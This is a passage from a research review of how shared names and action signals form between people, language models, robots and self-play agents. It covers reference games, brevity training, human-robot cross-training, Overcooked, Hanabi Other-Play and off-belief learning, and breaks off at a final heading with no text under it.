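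Zeng and colleagues ran one or two extra sessions at each of GPT-5.2's higher reasoning settings. Accuracy in the last round was 92% at the low and medium settings and 100% at the high one, compared with 77% without reasoning. They saw no sign of common ground, because accuracy did not rise steadily from round to round. But two of these series had started at 92% and one at 100%, which left little or no room for improvement. With so few sessions, the results only suggest that reasoning helps a model keep track of the task.

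Members of both teams then investigated the disagreement together in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). They ran 40 sessions of the basket game between copies of GPT-5.2 or of the newer GPT-5.5. One prompt gave general advice to be concise but informative. The other told the director to make descriptions as short as possible and use only one or two words in later rounds.

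GPT-5.2 pairs used an average of 1,251 words per round with the general advice, and GPT-5.5 pairs used 710. The explicit instructions cut these averages by 63% and 76%, respectively. In the GPT-5.5 pairs, the combined length of the 12 basket descriptions fell from 59 words in the first round to 33 in the fifth, with names such as "bunny red eye", and accuracy was 97.5%. GPT-5.2 made more mistakes when it was brief, and its accuracy in the last round was 92.5%. The models could therefore use short names that relied on their shared history, but general advice was not enough to make them do so.

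Zeng, Paige and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to the prompts. The prompts explain when models shorten their descriptions, but probably not why accuracy rose in one experiment and fell in the other. GPT-5 pairs reached 99% accuracy in Jones and colleagues' first experiment without being told to be brief.

The models' access to earlier images may be a better explanation. In the original basket experiment, images from previous rounds disappeared for both GPT-5.2 and the human participants. People could remember the baskets, but GPT-5.2 had only the text of the conversation. The joint experiment kept the earlier images in the model's input and marked the right and wrong choices. Accuracy was then high with both prompts, even for GPT-5.2. The researchers did not run a version without the images, so they can't say how much difference the images made. If the difference was large,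 GPT-5.2 might also have been a much better director for people with the earlier images available.

Zeng and colleagues' original experiment also somewhat supports the idea that similar partners coordinate more easily. They paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and with Claude Opus 4.5, in both roles. The mixed pairs' accuracy in the last round ranged from 8% to 63%, below the 77% for two copies of GPT-5.2, although each combination again had at most two sessions.

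As of early December 2026, no published repeated reference game has used a model released in the second half of the year. The newest model in these experiments is GPT-5.5, which played only with copies of itself. The newest to play with people is GPT-5.2, so the poor results for pairs of a person and a model may not hold for newer models.

### Whose words the partners end up using

People and models have developed shared names in a simpler setting. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) gave them an artificial vocabulary for 27 displays, which varied in shape, colour and the number of shapes. At first, each display had an unrelated label, such as "watopo" or "pikuku". Participants studied 15 of the labels and then used them in a game in which the listener chose among four displays. They could change the labels as they played. The study included 15 human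 pairs, 15 pairs of Llama 3 70B agents and 15 mixed pairs.

The model's prompt listed its current vocabulary and noted which labels had worked the last time. Each new label it produced for a display replaced the old one. People had to rely on memory, and after the initial training they could reproduce only about 10% of the labels exactly. Human pairs still improved from 52% success in the first round to 80% in the fourth. Human-model pairs reached about 66%, compared with 25% for guessing, and were still improving.

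Mixed pairs used shorter and more varied labels than Llama pairs did, which made their vocabularies more like those of human pairs. Llama pairs tended to use one label for several displays, so only 62% of their labels were unique, compared with 84% for human pairs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the model was the more flexible partner in this experiment.

The labels are conventions but not necessarily shorthand, because they did not replace longer explanations. The task also avoided a difficulty of the tangram game, in which partners had to agree on whether a figure was a dancer or a set of triangles. Llama received each display as a written list of its shape, colour and number, so both partners divided it into the same features. The better result is therefore consistent with Jones and colleagues' explanation, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

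In another study, *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), people solved a puzzle with GPT-4.1. According to a summary by Zeng, Paige and colleagues, people were more likely to adopt the model's expressions than the model was to adopt theirs. The partners' reuse of each other's words was weak and declined over the rounds.

In groups, the outcome depends on how many members are models. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents (running Qwen2.5-VL-32B) describe a single tangram over 40 rounds. In each round, the software paired members at random. Both partners wrote a description, then saw each other's text and a score for how similar the two descriptions were. Chen and colleagues measured agreement as the average similarity of the group's final descriptions.

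| Share of agents in the group | Agreement at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 8% higher than with people only |
| 33.3% | 23% lower |
| 50% | 15% lower |
| 75% | 0.725 |

With few agents, the groups mostly settled on human descriptions, and the agents appeared to move towards the people, though that comparison is uncertain because there were only three agents. Once agents made up a third of the group, people moved towards the agents more than the reverse. With 75% agents, the group agreed about as strongly as with few agents, but on different language. Comparisons to animals or objects fell from 80% of the descriptions to 5%, and words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical" replaced words such as "rabbit" and "sit".

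The agents had an advantage because their descriptions resembled each other from the start and changed less over time. When Chen and colleagues told the agents to stick more firmly to their own wording, agreement fell by another 10%, but the agents had more influence on the ideas behind the final descriptions. A smaller version of the model disrupted agreement much less. However, nobody in this game had to identify a figure from its description. Similar wording earned a high score whether or not it would have helped a partner find the right tangram, so the results measure the spread of language rather than understanding.

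### Training a model to use shorthand

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a model to shorten its descriptions without giving it examples of people doing so. Their method uses simulated games between a speaker and a listener, both based on Google's Gemma 3 model:

1. The two models play 20 rounds with four images, so that each image is the target five times.
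2. In each round, the speaker produces four possible descriptions of the target, and the listener guesses an image from each one.
3. The program finds the shortest description that led to a correct guess. It marks this one as better than every description that was longer or led to a wrong guess.
4. One of the four descriptions, picked at random, becomes part of the game's history together with the listener's guess.
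5. After 400 to 500 games, the researchers train the speaker on these comparisons, which makes the preferred descriptions more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

In symbols, let V be the set of four descriptions in a round and u* the shortest successful one. The training data consist of all pairs

(u*, u), where u is in V and either |u| > |u*| or the listener guessed wrong after u.

The length |u| is the number of words. Suppose the speaker describes one of four beach photographs as "man in a red shirt flying a kite", "man in a red shirt", "red shirt" and "man", and the listener fails only on "man". The program ranks "red shirt" first. If the listener had also failed on "red shirt", the program would have ranked "man in a red shirt" first. The program never compares a description with those from earlier rounds. Shorter descriptions can rank first later in the game because the listener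 also has the earlier descriptions and answers, and may need fewer words to find the target.

Vaduguru and colleagues then tested the speaker with people. Over a game, its descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter while success rose by about 15%, and its descriptions of tangrams became 29% shorter while success rose by about 27%. By the fourth repetition of an image, people responded 52% faster to its descriptions of photographs and 35% faster to those of tangrams. At the end of the game, they also responded faster to it than to the versions of Gemma without this training. Its word novelty rate was low and fell further, so it was reusing words as well as dropping them. Like people, it tended to drop grammatical words and keep nouns, verbs and adjectives.

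The speaker had to be trained for both success and brevity. A speaker trained only for success was more accurate, but it repeated whole descriptions, and its messages became 7% longer over the game. The researchers used GPT-5-mini instead of people as the listener for a speaker trained only for brevity. With photographs, that speaker's accuracy fell almost to chance, as Hawkins and colleagues' model of effort and success would predict.

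The experiment shows that a model can learn to introduce shorthand that people understand, even when it trained with another model as its listener. It doesn't show that the model can learn shorthand from people, because the model was always the speaker and the human listeners could only click on an image. The games were also short enough for the model to keep the whole history in its input. A second model, Pixtral, shortened its descriptions of photographs by only 13% in a test with a simulated listener.

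Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, trained a model on examples from human language instead of simulated games. They searched 2,000 television scripts for people and things that characters mention repeatedly. When a later mention was shorter than the first, they created a pair of training examples in which the short form was preferred and a repeat of the original phrase was rejected. They made about 11,000 such pairs, and another 10,000 that taught the model to prefer the full phrase for a first mention, when nobody could yet understand the short form. The model also learned to produce a special marker before anything it was mentioning again.

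The trained models played a text-only game in which the speaker had to describe one of four everyday items without naming it. Over six rounds, messages became 26% shorter for a version of Gemma 2 (from 42 characters to 31) and 14% shorter for a version of Llama 3.1. People's messages shrank to 17 characters. The models' accuracy rose, and they introduced fewer new words. GPT-4o-mini played the listener, so this test does not show whether people would have understood the models equally well. On a separate test of general abilities, Gemma scored about the same as before and Llama scored 0.8 points lower.

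The human results in these comparisons describe people who formed stable names, and not everyone did. Hua and colleagues excluded the 35.5% of human speakers who kept changing their descriptions, in some cases because they had misunderstood the instructions. In Vaduguru and colleagues' study, a similar group included 9 of 30 human speakers in the photograph game and 6 of 12 in the tangram game. An untrained model's long, changing descriptions therefore differ from those of a typical successful human pair but resemble those of some people.

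Neither training method accounts for an outside reader. In the simulated games, the listener has the full history, so the program chooses a two-word name that works for this listener over a longer one that an outsider could also follow. The names are made of ordinary English words, which may help an outsider, but the training doesn't reward this. Television scripts may help somewhat, because writers want viewers to follow the dialogue, but those viewers have usually watched from the beginning. The examples of full first mentions teach a model to explain something when it first comes up, but not to explain it again to someone who joins halfway through.

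## What conventions arise between people and robots doing physical work?

People and robots that work on the same object can form conventions without using words. Each partner can see or feel what the other does, so an action that moves the work forward can also become a signal. In *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) asked people to place screws for a robot to drill. Some people wanted the robot to drill each screw as soon as it was in place, so every placed screw was a cue to start drilling. Others wanted to place all the screws first, so only the last one was a cue. The timing is a convention because either arrangement works if both partners expect it.

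Placing a screw can signal to a robot what to do next, but unlike a name such as "stair climber", which only communicates, it is also part of the job. The person therefore can't stop sending such signals without stopping work, and may send one by accident. A log of messages doesn't include these signals, and a video would show the screw going in but not what the robot had learned to do next. Software that runs a cooperative game such as Hanabi or Overcooked at least records every move that could have been a signal, whereas a workshop may have no record of a pause or a tug.

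### Learning a partner's timing

Cross-training is a method from human teams, in which members swap jobs to learn what the others need. Nikolaidis and Shah adapted it for a robot that plans with a Markov decision process. This model has four parts: the possible states of the task, the actions open to the robot, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the probability T(s, a, s′) that the task then moves to state s′. The next state depends on what the person does, so T works as the robot's expectation about the person. Each training round had three steps:

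1. The person placed screws and the robot drilled according to its current plan. The program counted how often each state followed another and updated T.
2. The partners swapped jobs. The person drilled, and the robot placed screws in the way that T predicted the person would. For each drilling action that the person chose, the program raised R(s, a) by a fixed amount.
3. The program calculated the plan with the highest expected reward for the robot to use in the next round.

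The 36 participants trained for three rounds in a virtual environment and then worked with a real industrial robot. A comparison group rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad instead of swapping jobs. In both groups, the robot started with a plan that clearly differed from the person's.

In the cross-training group, the robot's plan after training matched 96% of the drilling actions participants wanted, compared with 75% in the other group. Nikolaidis and Shah then timed the real task for the 20 people who preferred to place the next screw while the robot drilled the last one. After cross-training, the person and robot moved at the same time for an average of 5.4 seconds, compared with 3.2 in the other group. People spent 7.2 seconds waiting, compared with 10.2. Some waited because they weren't sure what the robot would do next, and others because it had learned the wrong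 plan.

The researchers also measured the robot's uncertainty about the person's next action, using the entropy rate:

H = −Σₛ μ(s) · Σₛ′ T(s, π(s), s′) · log T(s, π(s), s′)

Here π(s) is the robot's action in state s, and μ(s) is the long-run share of time the task spends in that state. If the robot gives two possible next states equal probability, the inner sum, with its minus sign, is 1 using base-2 logarithms. If training shifts the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, this value drops to 0.47. Among the 28 participants who kept the same preference throughout, the robot's uncertainty fell further with cross-training than with ratings.

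Swapping jobs gives the person a chance to adapt too, but most participants kept their original preference, so the robot probably did most of the adapting. The comparison also favoured cross-training because a person who takes over the drilling shows the robot exactly which action to take and when, while a rating only indicates whether the robot's own choice was acceptable. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a robot can learn a person's timing from a demonstration, but weaker evidence that the two partners settled on the timing together.

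### Resistance and touch

A partner can also signal by refusing to move. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) had 151 people carry a table out of a room with a robot in an online task with video clips and buttons. The team did better if the robot faced the door, because its sensors could then detect the exit, but the researchers set up the task so people would tend to prefer the other direction. If the partners tried to turn the table in opposite directions, it didn't move.

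The robot had to decide whether to insist or give way. Its model assumed that, after a disagreement, a person switches to the robot's plan with probability α, called the person's adaptability. If the person persists, the robot revises its belief about α by Bayes' rule:

P(α | person persists) ∝ (1 − α) · P(α)

Suppose the robot starts by treating the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely, so its average estimate is 0.5. After one refusal the estimate falls to 0.25, and after a second to 0.17. (In the experiment, the starting beliefs came from earlier participants' behaviour.) The better direction was worth 20 points and the other 15, and points lost a tenth of their value with each step. Insisting was therefore worthwhile only while the person seemed likely enough to switch.

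When the robot could signal only through its actions, 60% of participants switched to its plan. When it could also give a command such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", all participants switched, and they trusted it about as much. When it could instead say that it thought it knew the best way, 79% switched, which was not a statistically clear improvement over actions alone. Some participants didn't believe the statement. Even among those who heard commands, explanations of the robot's behaviour differed. One participant thought that it wanted to see the doorway, which was close to the truth, and another thought that it wanted to be in control. So people can respond to a signal as intended without agreeing on the reason for it.

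*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports that, in three kinds of task, robots using this approach performed significantly better with people than robots that only adapted to the person, and people trusted both about equally. But the people in these experiments mostly adapted by accepting a plan that the robot already had, so the partners didn't create a new signal. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) explains that the model also assumes people base their decisions on only the last few interactions. That may suit a quick task, but such a model couldn't represent a signal that partners agreed on weeks ago and rarely use.

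Participants in the online task could not feel the table's resistance. To study physical contact, van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors*, had 18 students each cross a field four times with a large, heavy robot on a leash, collecting hidden virtual objects along the way. Only the robot had the objects' locations, and only the student could judge the way to the goal. The team started with 60 points, lost one every second and gained 10 for each object.

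An operator steered the robot by rules that the students had to discover. The robot followed the student when the leash was tight, and kept to its own route or headed for an object when the leash was loose. The students rated the collaboration as more fluent over time. Six of them led at first and gradually left the leash loose more often, while another six kept it tight most of the time. The students who gradually loosened the leash tended to score better, though the groups are too small for a firm conclusion.

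The signal sometimes failed. One student wanted to keep searching and gave the leash short tugs to get the robot to follow. The robot had already collected every object, so it headed for the goal whenever the leash went slack, and the student gave in. A partner who could learn might have come to treat short tugs as a request to search again, but the operator followed fixed rules, so only the student could adapt. A tight leash is also a less arbitrary signal than a name for a tangram, since anyone who has walked a dog could guess what it means.

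### A signal that both partners shaped

*Becoming Team Members* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx, 2021) describes another experiment, in which both the person and the robot learned. Twenty-four people each worked with a simulated robot to dig out an earthquake victim. The person could move only small rocks, while the robot could also move large ones and break them. Each team played one layout five times and a harder one three times. The robot chose among three ready-made routines: picking up all the rocks, handling large rocks more passively, and breaking rocks. It learned which routine to use at each stage from the time the team took and the harm to the victim.

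Seven of the 21 people in the analysis learned to steer the robot by waiting on top of a rock they wanted it to pick up or break. Six others alternated between working and waiting for the robot to act, and eight did not adapt. With the seven who steered it, the robot learned to use the passive and breaking routines more often, even before the harder layout made them more useful. Van Zoelen and colleagues conclude that each partner's learning supported the other's. A routine worked better once the person knew how to use it, so the robot was more likely to choose it again.

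This is the closest any of these experiments came to a signal that a person and a machine worked out together. But the researchers did not test the difference statistically, and the cause could run the other way, since a robot that happened to use those routines more often would have given its partner more chances to discover the signal. The robot's routines were also fixed, so it couldn't give waiting a new meaning, and the partners could settle only how much to rely on the signal. After eight runs, neither the people nor the robots had clearly converged on a stable way of working.

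The experiment also shows how easily work and communication become confused. One behaviour that van Zoelen and colleagues recorded was keeping away from a partner to avoid sending an unwanted message. A person who knows that the robot responds to waiting has to be careful where they stop to think, because the robot may respond to the pause.

### How speech and gesture shorten together

People often combine words with gestures when they explain physical work, and both can change with repetition. In *Gesturing Toward Abstraction*, Maeda, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) studied this in human pairs to help design machines that can take part in such conventions. They first ran an online experiment with 49 pairs who could use only text. An instructor told a builder how to arrange eight blocks into two towers, and the same three towers recurred over 12 trials. References to single blocks fell from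 7.3 to 3.6 per trial, while references to whole towers rose from 0.6 to 1.1. One instructor who had described two horizontal blocks side by side later wrote "upside down U". The pairs' vocabularies diverged from one another, as in the tangram games.

Twenty pairs then built towers from real blocks in laboratory sessions of about an hour. The partners sat in separate rooms and wore augmented-reality headsets. The builder heard the instructor's recorded voice and saw a moving model of the instructor's hands. The instructor received a photograph of the result. The three towers resembled a C, an L and a tree, and each came up four times in different positions. The success rate rose from 74% to 98%, and instructions became shorter.

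Most instructors introduced a name for a tower at the end of their first explanation, when the builder already knew which blocks it covered. In later rounds they began with the name. At first, 19 of the 20 builders placed the blocks on the grid one by one, but by the last round 11 assembled the whole tower before placing it. An observer could see that change without hearing a word, but would have to know about the name to understand its cause.

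Instructors' speech shrank, but their gestures did not always shrink with it. Once a tower had a name, instructors more often used both words and gestures to show its position, which was new each time. For single blocks, eight of the 20 instructors shifted towards vague words such as "here" with a gesture to show the position, while four relied more on words alone.

Maeda and colleagues explain this with a model that resembles the one by Hawkins and colleagues but counts two kinds of effort:

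U = βᵢ · Σ ln P(tₛ | mₛ) − βᵤ · Σ C(uₛ) − βₕ · Σ C(hₛ)

The sums run over the steps of an instruction. P(tₛ | mₛ) is the chance that the builder understands step tₛ from message mₛ, and C(uₛ) and C(hₛ) are the costs of the message's words and gesture. The three β values weight these three terms. In simulations, the model predicts that instructions shorten as partners learn names for towers, from six steps to two, one for the tower and one for its position.

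The model also predicts that people for whom speech is costly will use vaguer words and more gestures, and that people for whom gestures are costly will do the opposite. The researchers estimated the following weights from how instructors described the positions of blocks:

| Instructors | Weight on the effort of speech | Weight on the effort of gesture |
|---|---|---|
| All, first round | 20.3 | 9.2 |
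| Those who shifted towards gestures, last round | 21.0 | 3.1 |
| Those who shifted towards words, last round | 6.2 | 10.2 |

The simulated instructors then closely matched the real ones. But Maeda and colleagues had chosen the last-round weights to fit the last-round behaviour, so the match doesn't show that the model could have predicted how an instructor would behave.

A written transcript of the simulated task would omit the gesture that shows the builder which position "here" means. The grid has nine positions, all equally likely, so a reader with only the words would have a one in nine chance of guessing the right one.

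### What others can tell from the actions

Even teammates may struggle to infer each other's reasons from their actions. In *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021), 18 students worked in pairs, using tablets to direct nine robots that pushed objects to targets. Each pair played four games of up to eight minutes. They could not communicate in one game, could talk and gesture in another, and in a third could see on their tablets what the other person was doing with the robots and objects. In the remaining game they could talk and gesture and also see this information on their tablets.

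The students felt that they understood a teammate's actions and intentions better with the display than with no communication, and better still when they could talk instead. Talking and the display together ranked first for understanding actions, while talking alone ranked first for understanding intentions. These are the students' own ratings, and the teams scored about the same number of points in every condition. The display also included a log of the teammate's latest commands, so someone who could see only the robots moving would have had less information.

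None of these experiments tested whether a bystander could read the signals. The nearest evidence comes from the researchers who analysed the leash videos. Two coders agreed almost perfectly on visible behaviour, such as whether the leash was tight, in the four recordings that both coded. When it was unclear what a student was trying to do, however, the researchers had to consult the interviews. The experiments were also short, and in several of them only one side could learn:

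| Experiment | Length | Who adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling screws (Nikolaidis and Shah) | Three training rounds, then the real task | Mainly the robot |
| Carrying a table (Nikolaidis and colleagues) | A short online task | Both, within plans set in advance |
| Walking a robot on a leash (van Zoelen and colleagues) | Four rounds | The person |
| Clearing rocks (van Zoelen and colleagues) | Eight runs | Both, in some teams |
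| Building towers (Maeda and colleagues) | About an hour in the laboratory | Both people; no robot took part |
| Directing nine robots (Patel and colleagues) | About 105 minutes | The people |

Designers can avoid some of the difficulty by choosing the signals themselves, though newcomers may still misread them. Tanjim, St. George and colleagues (2025), in *Help or Hindrance*, tested a robotic hospital cart that helped teams find supplies and remember medication during simulated emergencies. In the pilot study, participants could not work out what the cart's alert sounds meant, and they found the spoken prompt "Kindly open drawer 1" too long. They often searched the drawers while the cart was still speaking. For the main study, with 84 people, the researchers shortened the prompt to "Drawer 1" and numbered the drawers. The new prompt was as brief as many pairs' private names, but a newcomer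 could understand it from the drawer's label alone.

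## What do cooperative games show about conventions carried by actions?

Researchers can use a complete record of a cooperative game to test what a partner learned from an action. They can also train agents for far longer than a person could play. Most of these agents learn by self-play, in which an agent plays with a copy of itself and keeps whatever raises the team's score. The copies can settle on any convention that works for them, because neither plays with a partner who has different habits.

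Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game much like Schelling's heads or tails. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents in self-play soon agree on one of the nine and score 1 point every time. Another pair will probably have agreed on a different lever, so agents that swap partners match about one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. Strangers would do better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out, but self-play never leads to it.

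### Kitchen habits that people don't share

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that such habits also cause trouble when agents play with people. They built a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen, put onions in a pot and earn 20 points for each soup they serve. For each of five kitchens, they trained one agent by self-play, another in a small population of agents that played with each other, and a third with a program that imitated how people played together in recorded games.

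Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each person with one kind of agent. The agent that had trained with imitations of people earned the highest scores in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of the other two agents in the rest. Its overall advantage over both was statistically significant after Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games in which people did not cooperate. With those games included, its advantage over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance.

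The researchers' informal observations suggest why self-play agents did worse. In a ring-shaped kitchen, these agents usually acted as if everyone would circle in the same direction during a given part of the job. People had no such preference, so the two collided until the person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the agent used only the top one and waited there for the person to deliver the soup, while the person was filling the bottom pot. Some people learned the agent's habits and worked around them, which probably reduced the difference in scores.

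One remedy is to train an agent with partners that follow several conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested this in the ring-shaped kitchen, where people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner. Only the agent trained on diverse conventions beat that average. The convention that ordinary self-play would have found was the best fit in about half of the situations where the choice mattered, so the agent needed other conventions for the rest. More recently, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reported still better coordination from an agent whose training varied both the partner and the environment. In that study, 73 people played with this agent and with five earlier kinds.

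### Hanabi and the cross-play test

Walking clockwise is a convention that carries no message. Players have more reason to send messages through their moves in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, because they can see their partner's cards but not their own. The team builds a stack for each of five colours, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point per card, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives one of a limited number of hints. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points to every matching card in their partner's hand. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives.

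A hint reveals only a colour or a number, so a team does better if the partner can also infer what to do from the choice of hint. Self-play agents find such signals, but people can't guess what they mean. Carroll and colleagues cite a pair of agents that used a hint about red or yellow to mean that the partner's newest card was playable.

Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs to see whether their conventions match. Hu and colleagues tested 12 agents trained with a leading self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with each other. One agent used a particular colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, while another treated the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) had already found that separately trained agents scored barely above zero together.

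### Other-Play: preventing agreement on labels

Hu and colleagues designed Other-Play to stop agents from relying on labels that they could have assigned differently. It works in three steps:

1. The researchers list the ways of relabelling the game that leave its rules unchanged. In Hanabi, any exchange of colours does so.
2. At the start of each training game, the program relabels the colours at random and separately for each agent. A card that is red to one agent may be blue to the other.
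3. The agents train as they would in self-play, but can succeed only with strategies that work whatever the relabelling.

In symbols, self-play and Other-Play look for different best strategies:

self-play: maximise J(π¹, π²)

Other-Play: maximise the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all φ

J is the team's expected score, π¹ and π² are the partners' strategies, and φ is a relabelling. In the lever game, φ can turn "choose lever 3" into a choice of any of the nine levers worth 1 point, so that strategy has an expected score of only 0.11. No relabelling can swap the 0.9 lever with any of the others, so choosing it always earns 0.9.

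Other-Play raised the average cross-play score in Hanabi from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also trained to predict whether a card was playable. Twenty members of a board game club played one game with the best of these agents and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. This self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with others that differed only in their random starting point. Good cross-play scores therefore don't guarantee that people will understand an agent.

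Some conventions still work after the colours are relabelled, such as one agent's use of a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), Other-Play agents also tend to hint a card's number to say that it is playable. A partner who uses colours for this purpose will misunderstand them.

### Off-belief learning: adding conventions one level at a time

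Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, changed how an agent interprets its partner's past moves:

1. The method starts with an agent that chooses its moves at random. If this agent hints red, the partner learns which cards are red but nothing from the choice of red.
2. A separate network learns to predict a player's hidden cards as if all past moves had come from the random agent.
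3. The new agent imagines a hand that fits these predictions, plays on from there with a partner that uses the same new strategy, and learns from the result. This produces the level 1 agent.
4. The researchers repeat the process with level 1 in place of the random agent to produce level 2, and so on.

The agent values its position as follows:

V(h) = Σ B₀(z | h) · V₁(z)

Here h is what the player has observed, z is a possible complete state of the game, and B₀(z | h) is the probability of that state if the earlier agent had made all the past moves. V₁(z) is the expected score if both players use the new strategy from then on. The agent therefore plans with a capable partner but interprets that partner's past moves as if the earlier agent had made them.

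In one small game, Alice can see whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. The team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light without losing any points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Self-play agents use the light, but some pairs switch it on for a dog and others for a cat. In cross-play they gain 10 points about half the time and lose 10 the other half. Level 1 agents remove the barrier and earn 5 points with any other Level 1 agent.

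In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues also tested the agents with a partner that hinted by colour and with one that imitated human games:

| Training method | With a copy | In cross-play | With the colour-hinting agent | With the imitation of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
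| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The level 1 agents reached almost 21 points by reading hints literally, so the conventions at level 4 added only about three points. Those conventions still satisfy Lewis's definition, since other rules would have worked. But Hu and colleagues proved that, apart from errors in training, each starting strategy leads to a single result, so separately trained agents end up with nearly the same rules.

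The proof applies only when players take turns. If they move at the same time, as in the lever game, the method is no better than self-play unless the researchers impose an order. The agents also can't agree on a new convention during a game, which people often do, so they can't develop shorthand with a particular partner.

### How to measure a convention without knowing its rule

A low cross-play score shows that partners relied on a convention, but not what it was or when they used it. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, introduced a more direct measure for Hanabi. For each card that someone plays, a program calculates the chance that the play will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see. The measure compares these predictions with what happened:

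convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

Suppose hints have shown that a card is red or blue and has a number from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 will fit. After ruling out the visible cards, the card could be any of eight copies: one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, one blue 2, two blue 4s and one blue 5. Three of the eight would fit, so the predicted chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%.

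Suppose this is one of five plays, and the other four have predicted failure rates of 50%, 37.5%, 50% and 0%. The average across all five is 40%. If only one play fails, the actual rate is 20% and the gap is 20 percentage points. The play with a predicted failure rate of 0% was certain to succeed, so we can't learn anything about conventions from it.

Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap tends to zero over many games if the deck is fairly shuffled, the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content, and the player uses only what the game has shown. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, then used the measure to compare people with five levels of off-belief agents:

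| Players | Predicted failure rate | Actual failure rate | Convention gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| Level 1 agents | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Level 2 agents | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| Level 3 agents | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| Level 4 agents | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| Level 5 agents | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

People and higher-level agents played cards that looked much riskier on a literal reading, yet they seldom failed. The gap between apparent risk and actual failure was largest for people, but their games averaged only 18.5 points, compared with about 21 for level 1 agents and 24.2 for level 5. An observer therefore can't tell from a strong score how much a team relies on convention.

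The human data come from 425 games on a website whose players publish and teach their conventions. Even players who had barely met had a gap of about 22 points, so most of these conventions probably came from the community, like "espresso", and few from a pair's own history, like "stair climber". The gap doesn't prove that partners share a rule, because a player who simply prefers to give hints about playable cards will also produce a positive gap if the partner plays those cards.

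### Hints about a different card

Fukushima and Puphal sorted the plays by what had happened just before them. Three quarters of the level 5 gap came from cards that an agent played immediately after its partner had hinted their colour. A colour hint does not reveal a card's number, so the predicted failure rate was 41.1%, but only 0.8% of these plays failed. The agents evidently treated a colour hint as a signal to play the card. People had almost the same gap in this situation, at 40.9 points compared with 40.3 for the agents.

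The difference was clearest when a hint pointed to one card and the partner then played another. After colour hints of this kind, the gap was 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for level 5 agents. In 193 cases, people played a card that no hint had pointed to. The predicted failure rate for these plays was 69.6%, but only 5.7% failed. This fits a convention that the players call a finesse, in which a player hints at one card to tell the partner to play another from an agreed position in the hand.

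The same pattern appeared in a separate collection of games from the same website. None of the agents at the five levels learned it, possibly because each can interpret a hint only as the level below would have meant it. So people use a kind of signal that the agents lack, but they use it rarely. Together with similar plays after number hints, these plays make up about 4% of human plays and, by the published figures, account for only about 2 of the 26 points in the human gap.

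The absence of a hint may also be a signal. When level 1 agents played their newest card without any hint about it, they succeeded less often than predicted, by 13.9 points, while level 5 agents succeeded more often than predicted, by 23.5 points. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the partner might have acted if the card had been dangerous. Similarly, matchers in the tangram game could accept a description by not objecting.

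Fukushima and Puphal could name the finesse because players had written the rule down. They could measure the effect of some of the level 5 agents' signals but not explain it. The largest gaps, about 62 points, came from cards whose colour a partner had hinted some turns earlier. The gap doesn't show whether the player relied on the original hint or on the absence of a warning from the partner since then.

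### Blocking a signal

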